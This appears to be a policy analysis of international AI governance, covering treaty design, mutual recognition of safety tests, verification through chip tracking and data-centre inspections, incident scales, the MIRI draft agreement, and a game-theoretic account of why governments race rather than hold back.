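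### Accepting another country's tests

Mutual recognition usually depends on a common standard. Trager and colleagues note, for example, that Chinese law recognises foreign pilots' licences and aircraft certificates if the issuing country's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's. In electrical engineering, the organisations that certify products under an international scheme review one another's work, and participating countries may not repeat the tests. A country that loses confidence in another's certificates can normally stop accepting them, without a central body having to punish anyone.

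For AI, recognition could remove some of the duplication between national laws. If ten countries each required their own $2 million pathogen test, a developer would pay $20 million. With full recognition, it would pay for only one test, and the scarce specialists who run such tests could examine other models.

Having every country accept a single laboratory's result would also remove a safety margin. If that laboratory detects a dangerous ability 80% of the time, a dangerous model has a 20% chance of getting through. If three equally good laboratories test the model independently, and a positive result from any one of them blocks the release, the chance is 0.2³, or 0.8%. Real laboratories often use the same methods and would miss some of the same dangers, so the actual difference would be smaller.

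Developers could also choose the least demanding laboratory. If five recognised laboratories had detection rates between 60% and 90%, a developer in a hurry might prefer the one at 60%, and the strictest country would get no benefit from its better tests. Countries could reduce this risk by auditing one another's laboratories and requiring a second laboratory to test for the few abilities that could cause a worldwide disaster. One accepted test would usually be enough for local matters such as labelling.

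### Do treaties achieve their aims?

In 2022, the legal scholar Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the first systematic attempt to answer this question across fields. They searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties, according to Hoffman in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They could combine only 82 of these studies in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier research. The analysis covered 53 treaties, according to co-author Mathieu Poirier in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*.

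Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. The researchers found no significant average benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Some treaties may have done harm. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for breaking them. A government could likewise sign an AI safety treaty to reassure its neighbours without supervising its AI developers.

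Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design choice associated with better results. Enforcement meant that a court, committee or other authority could impose a specific consequence, such as a financial penalty or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency showed no such benefit. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement. Treaties negotiated in smaller groups tended to have larger effects, perhaps because big conferences weaken a text until everybody can accept it.

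These results seriously challenge any AI agreement that relies on reporting and audits alone, but the method has limits. It converts each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). This allows comparisons between outcomes as different as pollution and child labour, but it hides the size of the effect. A treaty that cut pollution by 10%, with a standard error of 5 percentage points, would score 2, the same as one that cut it by 1% with a standard error of half a point.

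The treaties in the sample also weren't chosen at random. More than 250,000 exist, and researchers study only those for which they can find data. Countries choose which treaties to join, and if governments accept penalties mainly when they already intend to comply, enforcement will look more effective than it is. The team planned in advance to compare studies by field, enforcement and research method, and published that plan as *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*. This makes it less likely that the researchers picked their comparisons to suit the results, but it can't remove the bias caused by countries choosing what to sign.

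An average for a whole field is also weak evidence about any particular treaty. The Montreal Protocol is an environmental agreement, and few people think it failed. Where studies found no significant effect, the cause may be poor data rather than an ineffective treaty.

Treaty effects were largest in studies that measured them from signing, much smaller in those that measured from ratification, and absent in those that measured from entry into force. Hoffman's team concludes that negotiation itself changes how governments behave. But governments may sign when they have already begun to change their behavior, in which case the treaty gets credit for a trend that started before it.

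Trager and colleagues cite the study as evidence that agreements with a trade component are much more likely to work. This somewhat overstates the results. The study found that treaties about trade and finance worked, and that enforcement was associated with better results in other areas. It did not show that trade penalties make a safety treaty effective. The Montreal Protocol is better evidence for that, but it is a single case.

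### A framework convention for AI

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) applies the Vienna and Montreal structure to AI. The paper, from the Canadian think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation, proposes a convention that would commit countries to "beneficial, safe and inclusive" AI for all humanity and establish a regular conference of its members. Protocols could then cover up to nine subjects, including access to AI, its military uses and the sharing of its economic gains.

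A protocol on public safety would come first, because its authors consider the possible harm so severe and think it could arrive within a few years. Common restrictions would depend on which of four levels of worldwide risk an AI system posed:

- **Negligible:** countries could regulate the system as they wished, or not at all.
- **Manageable:** developers and users would need a licence. National authorities could issue it, but would have to follow common standards, which might include independent safety tests and protection against theft.
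- **Tolerable:** only a joint international laboratory could develop and run the system.
- **Unacceptable:** nobody could develop it until better safety methods were available.

The first two levels fit a framework with local rules. The third goes much further because a country would have to leave its most valuable AI work to a laboratory it did not control. Governments would therefore argue most over which risks count as manageable.

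The proposal doesn't set that boundary. It notes that regulators typically require the yearly chance of severe core damage at a nuclear plant to be below one in 10,000, and suggests that negotiators look to such industries for guidance. But a damaged reactor core usually threatens one region at most, so a limit for worldwide disasters would presumably have to be much lower.

Scientists would estimate the risk, and if they disagreed, regulators would use the most cautious of the reasonable estimates. If these ranged from one in a million to one in 1,000, the regulators would assume one in 1,000. This gives developers a strong reason to improve the science, because better evidence could move their system to a lower level. It also gives great influence to whoever decides which estimates are reasonable. The proposal includes a scientific commission to assess risks, a political council to set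 the levels, an agency to write standards and monitor countries, and an adjudicator for disputes.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues want a core group of countries to adopt the protocol first and everyone else to join eventually. They acknowledge that much of the technology for detecting dangerous training runs isn't ready and that it may be impossible to get enough assurance about unprecedented systems. Countries might also sign the convention's general aims and then fail to agree on the safety protocol. That would leave them with a treaty without enforcement, the type with the worst prospects in Hoffman's study.

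### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues draw on international regulation of aviation and shipping, and on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits them, while national regulators would oversee developers. A government with a leading AI industry may find this easier to accept than nuclear-style international inspections, because fewer outsiders would see its companies' secrets.

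To get a certificate, a country would have to adopt the common standards and show that it could enforce them. One version would require licences for developers of models trained with more than about 10^24 operations, companies that use large amounts of computing power for training, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A data centre could not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer. The proposed model threshold is now very low, at a hundredth of California's, though the proposal anticipated that regulators would need to adjust it.

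Countries that couldn't afford a specialist regulator could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them, but their own courts would still impose the penalties. The organisation might reserve some board seats for whichever countries had the most advanced AI at the time, and keep others for the remaining countries.

Certified countries would enforce the rules by banning imports of products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. In the stronger version, a country would have to pass these trade bans to keep its own certificate. This would make punishment automatic, and avoiding it would take political effort. Usually, somebody has to organise the punishment of a country that breaks an agreement, and everyone hopes that others will take on the burden.

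The pressure to join would depend heavily on which countries were already members. Suppose ten countries have equally large AI markets, and one of them would save an amount equal to 30% of its AI export income by keeping its rules lax. If two of the nine foreign markets are closed to uncertified countries, staying out would lose it about 22% of that income, which is less than it saves, so it does not join. If three are closed, it would lose about 33%, so it joins. Departures can reverse this process, and Trager and colleagues warn that one important market's departure could set off a series of others.

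Import bans would also be harder to apply to AI than to ships or aircraft. Customs officers can identify an uncertified vessel, but they may not know whether a car's designers used an uncertified model, and downloaded software does not pass through customs. The proposal acknowledges that software controls would have to improve. It covers only civilian AI, so a military programme could train a model above every threshold without affecting its country's certificate.

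### Many institutions instead of one treaty

The Carnegie Endowment predicted in 2024 that AI governance would take a less orderly form, a "regime complex" of overlapping institutions with no single authority above them. Climate policy already works this way, with treaties, scientific panels, development banks, city networks and groups of companies each addressing part of the problem.

Dividing AI governance among several bodies suits a technology with so many uses. The World Health Organization can write guidance on medical AI while the International Civil Aviation Organization works on AI in aircraft, and a dispute in one doesn't have to stop progress in the other. Nearly every country can join a scientific panel, while a few countries with the necessary expertise agree on security tests. Governments can begin with nonbinding principles where they aren't ready for a treaty.

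The drawbacks are gaps, duplication and forum shopping, in which a government goes to whichever body is most likely to agree with it. Two rival groups of countries could each recognise only their own safety tests. The Carnegie Endowment cites cyberspace as a warning of how far disagreement between major powers can divide global governance.

A few gaps are tolerable for many uses of AI, because a hospital regulator, for example, can act even if international guidance is incomplete. Gaps are much more dangerous for the risks covered by the common minimum. If one institution covers cloud computing, another covers exports and a third publishes voluntary tests, a developer with its own data centre might escape any binding duty. A regime complex could supply the science, training and industry standards around a common minimum, but some agreement still has to make each host country responsible for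 its developers.

### From treaty aim to national law

The hypothetical wording below shows how a duty to test before release could pass through these legal levels. It follows the structure that Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose.

1. **Convention:** "The parties shall cooperate to prevent AI from causing worldwide and irreversible harm." No developer has to do anything yet.
2. **Protocol:** "Each party shall prohibit the release of a covered model until an accredited laboratory has tested it and the national authority has approved its safeguards." This binds states and makes the host government responsible.
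3. **Technical annex:** a list of the models covered, the abilities to test for, the tools and time that testers must use, and the results that require stronger safeguards.
4. **National statute:** a law that names the authority, gives it power to inspect and block a model, and sets penalties and a right of appeal.

The annex keeps numbers out of the treaty's main text, where changing them could require every parliament's approval. The statute can refer to "the current annex", so that a revised test applies to companies automatically, or it can require the national regulator to copy each revision into its own rules. Automatic updating is faster, but some constitutions may not let a legislature hand over that power.

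Each jurisdiction would have to change its existing laws differently. The EU already requires testing and would have to add approval before release. California would have to change more, because its law relies on developers' own frameworks. A federal statute might be simpler. China would have to extend its security assessment of public AI services to pathogens and loss of control, and cover models that companies release for download without running a public service.

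Suppose a laboratory in South Korea finds that a Korean developer's model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The Korean authority refuses approval until the developer adds safeguards and the model passes a second test. Other countries accept the result under mutual recognition, though the EU might demand its own test. If the Korean authority approved the model despite the failed test, auditors could report this, and members could bar Korean models from their markets.

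The protocol would also need to define "release." If it meant only a public launch, a company could use an untested model internally for months. The protocol could require initial tests before any internal use and fuller tests before outsiders get access, and set containment rules for the tests.

### Can a treaty keep pace with AI?

Critics have good reason to worry that treaties are too slow for AI. Four years passed between the signing of the Vienna Convention and the entry into force of the Montreal Protocol, and many AI developers would release several generations of models in that time. The Carnegie Endowment considered treaties impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term. It also noted that the UN's main climate science panel takes six to seven years to produce each round of assessments, and an AI report that took that long would be out of date when it appeared.

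Supporters of a framework convention reply that only the first agreement has to be slow. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries can tighten limits on listed chemicals through adjustments, which don't need ratification. The secretariat circulates a proposal at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it. The parties try to reach consensus, but can adopt the proposal by a two-thirds majority if that fails. According to *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, the decisions bind all parties, including those that voted against them, and normally take effect six months after official notice.

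This has worked in practice. The parties adopted one set of adjustments on 29 June 1990 that took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). They adopted another on 7 December 1995 that took effect on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1996). Each set took effect about eight months after adoption, or around 14 months after the process began if we include the six months' notice before the meeting.

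That is fast for international law but slow for AI. Epoch AI's best guess from February is that the computation needed to train an equally capable model falls tenfold a year. At that rate, it falls by a factor of 10^(14/12), or about 15, in 14 months, so a threshold of 10^26 operations that was right when proposed should be about 7 × 10^24 when it takes effect. Negotiators could propose the lower number at the start, but the right number is uncertain, because Epoch AI's range of twofold to fiftyfold a year gives a 14-month factor anywhere from about 2 to almost 100.

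An AI protocol would therefore need a quicker procedure than Montreal's. For example, a technical committee could revise tests every three months, with each revision taking effect after 30 days unless a set number of countries objected. Several small scientific panels could divide the work of supplying evidence, as three do under Montreal. The risk is that governments would be giving the committee power over companies worth trillions of dollars. The United States and China would probably demand a veto, which would slow the procedure or stop it when they disagreed.

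Even a fast procedure helps only with dangers that the protocol already covers. To add a new chemical, Montreal's members need an amendment rather than an adjustment, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. They agreed in 2016 to reduce hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants that warm the climate, but the United States ratified the amendment only in 2022, and by January 2026 about 25 countries still had not. If an AI protocol covered only pathogens and cyberattacks, adding a new kind of danger could take similarly long. Drafters could avoid this by covering any AI ability that might cause worldwide and irreversible harm and letting the annex specify the tests, though countries would then be agreeing to duties they couldn't foresee.

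Local rules provide some protection in the meantime. A government that discovered a new danger could block a model the same day, as Britain stopped the flights to Sharm el-Sheikh. If the developer were based in that country, everyone would benefit immediately. Otherwise, the government could protect its own market but would have to persuade the developer's home government to act.

Reaching the first agreement is still the slowest step. Trager and colleagues suggested that governments could settle their organisation's structure within six months of a summit and leave the standards until later. They also thought a small group of countries might have to start, which fits Hoffman's finding about small negotiating groups and the Montreal Protocol's start with 24 countries. But most countries that could join such a group quickly don't host a frontier developer, so a treaty among them would cover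 very few frontier models, however often they updated its annex.

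## Checking compliance across borders

Even if every country that hosts a frontier developer joined a treaty, each would rely on its own regulator to enforce it, and the others would want proof that the regulator was doing its job. A regulator may lack the skill to supervise a frontier developer, or its government may tell it not to look too closely. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, warns that a regulator could be "either unaware or complicit" while a laboratory moved towards superintelligence. It gives the example of China's securities regulator, which blocked the payments company Ant Group's share sale at the last minute in 2020 under pressure from the central authorities. Political pressure led to stricter enforcement in that case, but it could also make a regulator more lenient.

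Foreign governments would need to know where the large computing clusters are, what their owners use them for, what the resulting models can do, and what has gone wrong. No international system provides this information. The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI*, an overview of international initiatives, lists none that covers compliance.

| Method | What it can show | What it misses | Readiness |
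|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and data-centre accounting | Who owns the chips and where the large clusters are | Small clusters, and what any cluster is doing | Works for large sites |
| On-site inspection | Whether a declared site matches its declaration | Undeclared sites, and most of what the software does | Could start at once if governments gave access |
| Monitoring devices in or beside chips | Whether chips did only the declared work | Chips that nobody declared | Years away |
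| Independent model tests | Abilities that a model shows | Abilities that testers fail to bring out, and models they never receive | In use, often voluntarily |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and false declarations | Small, loyal teams | Ready once the law protects people who report |
| Shared incident reports | Failures, and patterns across companies | Failures that nobody notices or reports | National rules exist, but no common system |

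### Finding the chips

Inspectors could track new AI chips fairly easily because so few companies can make them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre.

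Chips already in use are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI traced about 78% of the world's frontier AI chips (15.7 million of 20.2 million) to the companies that own them. Epoch AI identified the buildings for only 15%, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more research could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for.

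Satellite images can help identify the largest data centres. In one test, software that examined these images found every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips, but missed all four smaller ones. This is a single public study, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

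These sizes determine which thresholds other countries can check. An H100 running at half its top speed performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 10,000 of them would take about 116 days to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations. Another country would have a fair chance of finding a site capable of such a run, unless its owner hid it. But 1,000 chips could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 in the same time, and satellites would probably miss them.

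### What nuclear inspectors count

Many proposals for checking AI borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA uses a unit called a significant quantity, roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb. For plutonium, it is 8 kilograms. Inspectors compare what a site should contain with what they measure:

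missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships out 15. It should then have 105 kilograms. If inspectors find 104.6, the missing 0.4 kilograms may be measurement error, but a gap of 9 kilograms would exceed a significant quantity and need an urgent explanation. Between visits, the IAEA relies on more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote.

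The same equation works for chips, which are easier to count than plutonium because they come in whole units with serial numbers. Deciding how many chips matter is harder, because the computation needed to train a dangerous model falls every year, while the amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics and changes little. Epoch AI's best guess is that the computation needed falls tenfold a year. At that rate, an inspectorate that could safely ignore clusters of fewer than 10,000 chips today would have to find clusters of 1,000 next year to give the same protection.

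Inspectors also learn little from a full inventory about how chips are used. The same chips can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a prohibited model in the afternoon. An inventory can reveal that plutonium has been stolen, but not that a model has been copied, because the original stays in place.

Arms inspectors have often checked compliance by measuring something physical. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors told the missiles apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. It argues that no equivalent measurement can reveal a harmful outcome from AI in advance.

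The politics also differ, because an AI agreement would have to start with the strongest countries. The IAEA's compulsory inspections apply mainly to countries without nuclear weapons, while the United States, China and the other three nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises open only civilian sites of their choosing. This makes the missile treaty a closer precedent than the IAEA. Under that treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah (Uppsala University, 2026).

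### Checking what chips are doing

Inspections of data centres need no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that inspections could start immediately if inspectors had physical access. Inspectors could match serial numbers to a register and compare the site's power use with what its declared chips should need. If an operator declares 10,000 H100s, which should draw about 10 megawatts, but the site steadily draws 14, inspectors can ask what is using the extra power.

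They would still need to know what the chips were computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three technical ways to find out. Security features inside a chip could keep a record of its work. Devices on the cables between chips could copy the data the chips exchange. Sensors could measure power use and other physical signs.

In a typical check, the company would declare which model it had trained on a cluster and what data it had used. Inspectors would then repeat randomly chosen parts of that job on a small cluster that both sides trusted. If the results matched and the declared jobs added up to all the work the original cluster could have done, that cluster would have had no spare capacity for a secret project.

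Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every practical problem they identified, but much of the equipment does not exist yet or has never been seriously tested against attempts to defeat it. Developers are working on devices that fit into existing data centres. According to *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, developers have mostly agreed on a basic version that would not require either country to trust the other's chips.

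### The network of government testing institutes

A model's abilities are hard to infer from outside, so a foreign government would want to test the model itself or rely on a tester it trusts. It would also need to know that the company later released the same model. Testers could record a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's files, and compare it with the fingerprint of the released version. Any further training would change the fingerprint, indicating that the model needed to be checked again.

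The nearest thing to an international testing body is a network of government institutes, which China has not joined. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

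The network has run three joint tests. In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same sets of questions. The questions covered school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages, and none measured a dangerous ability. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* explains that the teams recorded every choice they made, such as how much randomness to allow in the answers, to see how these choices affected the scores.

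The second test examined whether models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The institutes found that safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and that AI graders did not always agree with human graders. A laboratory that tests only in English could therefore approve a model that behaves worse in Telugu or Kiswahili.

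The third test covered AI agents. The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists the subjects as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), names participants from nine of the ten members, all but the United States, which has the most capable models. The Australian account of the second test doesn't name the United States either.

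All three exercises aimed to improve testing methods, and none gave a model a pass or a fail. Their main practical result is guidance for independent evaluators, which the network completed in July 2026. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers choosing suitable tests, drawing out a model's full abilities, keeping logs and making results comparable. Two countries that follow it should disagree less often about whether a model has crossed a threshold, which would make mutual recognition safer.

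But the network has no legal powers, so it can't demand a model, punish a company that refuses to provide one, or stop a release. Some members, such as the European Commission, have such powers at home but can't lend them to the others. NAAIMES (2026), the network's guidance document, presents evaluation chiefly as a way to support trusted adoption of AI. Turning the network into an inspectorate would require a new mandate, and probably a way for China to take part.

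### People who report violations

A secret project needs staff, and any of them might report it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but can't say how well they would work, because this depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are. If each of 200 employees had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. With 20 employees, it is about 18%. In a country that punishes whistleblowers harshly, each employee would be less likely to report, and their decisions would not be independent, since they would all share the same fear.

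A treaty could make violations easier to detect by cancelling secrecy agreements that prevent people from reporting them, and by offering asylum to those who do. Inspectors could also interview staff. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, which is a manageable number to cover.

### A common scale for AI incidents

Governments also need to learn about accidents, which may not involve any violation. Kaspersen and Wallach (2023), in *Envisioning Modalities for AI Governance*, called for a global AI observatory with a standard incident database, so that countries could compare reports and coordinate their responses. National reporting rules still differ, and governments have no shared scale for judging how serious an incident in another country is.

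Nuclear regulators have used the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale since 1990. It runs from 1 to 7, with each level about ten times as severe as the one below. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Three Mile Island rates 5, and the Chernobyl and Fukushima disasters rate 7. Regulators consider harm to people and the environment, damage to barriers inside the plant, and failures of safety measures that caused no harm.

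The last criterion would be especially useful for AI. On a scale modelled on the nuclear one, the July break-ins could have rated 2 or 3 even though nobody was hurt, because several layers of protection failed at once. An AI-assisted attack that closed a hospital might rate 4, and a worldwide loss of control would rate 7.

A severity scale like the one for nuclear events would be harder to apply to AI. Nuclear regulators can measure a release of radiation, but there is no common unit for a stolen password, a manipulated election and a leaked model. Early ratings can also be badly wrong. Japan first rated Fukushima 4, then raised it to 5 and then 7 within about a month. The country where a nuclear event happens rates it, and a government might choose a low rating to protect its reputation or a valuable company. An AI scale could let other countries request a review.

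### The MIRI draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks superintelligent AI is likely to cause human extinction, published a complete draft treaty in November 2025. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
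|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Prohibited |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Training with less than 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Keeping more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, together | Allowed only at declared and monitored sites |

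The upper limit is a hundredth of California's threshold and below what some developers were already using when MIRI wrote the draft. People could keep using existing models, and a technical body could make exceptions for uses like medicine and self-driving cars.

Each country would have 120 days to register its clusters and move them into declared sites. It would update the register at least every 90 days and normally give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. If another country suspected a hidden site, it could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours of approval. A country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

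Approving an inspection requires consensus in an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries rely on their own intelligence agencies. A treaty could also treat refusing an inspection as evidence of a violation. Baker and colleagues note that this is the practice in nuclear non-proliferation.

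The limit of 16 chips is also far below the cluster size anyone can reliably find. Scher and colleagues think locating clusters of 10,000 chips is probably fairly easy, locating clusters of 1,000 is uncertain, and below 100 it may become quite difficult. They chose 16 because 16 chips would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. That protection depends on training methods not becoming more efficient. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, then after two years 10^22 operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^24 today, and 16 chips could finish the training in about a week.

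For this reason, the draft also bans research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. This ban is its most controversial part. It would restrict scientific freedom, as Barnett's similar proposal would, and it is hard to check because a few researchers with ordinary computers could break it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such bans are normally a bad idea, but argue that a limit on computation alone would fail.

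Similarly, they admit that tracking chips and researchers could help authoritarian governments, but they consider this less dangerous than letting a handful of people control a superintelligence. People who think that superintelligence is distant, or that developers can make it safe, will find both arguments weak. Whether the whole design is justified depends on how likely extinction is, and experts disagree widely about that.

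The draft is more useful to a two-level framework as a collection of methods than as a common minimum. Only the council's members could veto decisions, so other countries would have little say over frontier AI. A narrower agreement could adopt the draft's chip register, notice periods and whistleblower protections without the halt or the research ban. Scher and colleagues suggest beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures because they see no political will for the full version.

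### How much it would cost and how long it would take

Research on verification rarely gives costs in dollars. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), for example, selected checks that governments could introduce within about a year, but assessed the costs to governments and companies qualitatively.

The United States keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, which gives a rough basis for estimating how many inspectors data centres would need. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, the size needed for about 100 H100s. At two inspectors per site, the larger data centres would need 670 to 2,650 people, which is feasible for a group of rich countries. Covering the smaller ones as well would bring the total to 20,000 to 60,000. Many of these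 data centres don't run AI, so fewer inspectors could be enough, but the estimate also predates much of the recent construction.

Technical monitoring could reduce the need for people, though not soon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that the most important mechanisms will take six to eight years or more, including about four years for enough new chips to come into use. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful and expect two to five years of development, after which they think engineers could adapt existing chips in one or two more. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) also think a serious effort could make data-centre checks possible within a few years.

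An agreement might not last that long without them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which the United States and China stop developing more capable AI but keep adding computing power. With more computing power, a country that secretly restarted development could overtake the other sooner. In Gan's example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but less than six months two years later. Its rival would have less time to react, so deterring cheating would require closer monitoring. Eventually, the burden of monitoring would outweigh the benefit of the pause for one of the countries.

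With Gan's starting numbers, the pause lasts about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to almost 32 months, while doubling the cost leaves the two countries without enough reason to ever begin. These figures depend on assumed values for what each country would gain, so they are not forecasts. The more reliable lesson is that cheaper monitoring can make an agreement last longer, and that governments should develop it before they need it.

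In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States and China use their existing talks on AI to prepare ways to check each other's compliance.

### Inspection and secrecy

The most useful inspections are also the most intrusive. An inspector who can see a company's training code can check almost any rule about it, but could also pass the code to a competitor. Inspecting a military data centre could expose war plans or intelligence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the ideal as proving that a country follows the rules without exposing its most important secrets. This is easy for road traffic data but may be impractical for state secrets.

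Such worries have blocked agreements before. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes how Soviet objections to on-site inspections delayed arms control during the Cold War. The agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other methods that needed no access. Inspectors reached the factory at Votkinsk only in the late 1980s, and they watched its gates without entering.

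Data centres could have similar limits. Inspectors could measure power and network traffic from outside the rooms that hold the chips. If they needed to examine the computing work, a sealed computer inside the building could compare it with the company's declaration and send out only a short result, such as "matches" or "does not match". Both countries would first inspect the device to make sure it did nothing else. Until such devices are ready, the MIRI draft would bar inspectors from taking data away and let the inspected country reject individual inspectors for challenge visits.

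Test results need protection too, because a full account of how a model helped with a pathogen could help an attacker. Canada's institute recommends that evaluators publish their aims and methods but withhold sensitive details, such as test questions about weapons. Other governments would then have to trust results they couldn't fully check, unless a few of their own specialists could see the withheld details.

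Protecting commercial secrets during inspections is the easier problem. Companies already let outsiders examine valuable information under contract, and a treaty could limit inspections to the few largest clusters. Military sites are much harder to inspect. The MIRI draft would allow lighter access and more automated checks at sensitive sites, which might persuade defence ministries to accept it. But a government that wanted to break the agreement would have good reason to call its best data centre sensitive, and its rivals would know this.

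## Why governments have not agreed

Better inspections would only help governments that want an agreement. Governments have not agreed mostly because of what each expects to gain or lose by holding back. Lack of attention is no longer the obstacle, since AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

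### When holding back pays

Suppose two rival countries each choose between racing, which means building the most powerful AI they can as fast as they can, and holding back until safeguards improve. If both hold back, each scores 0. A country that races alone gains an advantage worth G, but its haste adds a probability d of a disaster that would cost each country L. On average, it scores:

G − d × L

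Holding back is therefore better when d × L is greater than G. If G is 10 and L is 200, holding back is better when the chance of disaster is above 5%.

That assumes the other country holds back. If the other country races, a country that holds back loses F by falling behind and still shares the danger, so it scores −F − d × L. If it races too, neither country gets ahead but the danger roughly doubles, so each scores −2 × d × L. Racing is then the better reply unless d × L is greater than F. If F is 30, this second threshold is at d = 15%.

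| One country's score | d = 2% | d = 10% | d = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | 6 | −10 | −30 |
| It holds back while the other races | −34 | −50 | −70 |
| Both race | −8 | −40 | −80 |

At 2%, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and score −8, although both would have preferred 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back won't solve it, because each country gains by breaking the promise, but a penalty for racing can. A penalty above 6 would make racing alone worse than holding back, and a penalty above 26 would make holding back better even against a rival that raced.

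When d is 10%, the countries are in an assurance game. Each wants to hold back if the other holds back and to race if the other races, so the same two countries can end up at 0 or at −40, depending on what they expect of each other. A country should hold back if it thinks its rival's chance of holding back is greater than (F − d × L) ÷ (F − G), which is 50% here. It would need to be more than 90% sure if d were 6%, but only more than 10% sure if d were 14%. Inspections are especially valuable here because they can give each country that confidence. When d is above 15%, each country should hold back even without a treaty.

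Governments that disagree only about the size of the risk can therefore face different games. Suppose one government puts d at 2% and its rival puts it at 10%. The first will race whatever its rival does. The second would hold back if the first did, but it expects the first to race, so it races too. Better evidence about the risk might do more to prevent this than another round of diplomacy, provided both governments believed it. Chatham House doubts they would, because governments disagree over basic facts and private companies control most of the tests that could settle them.

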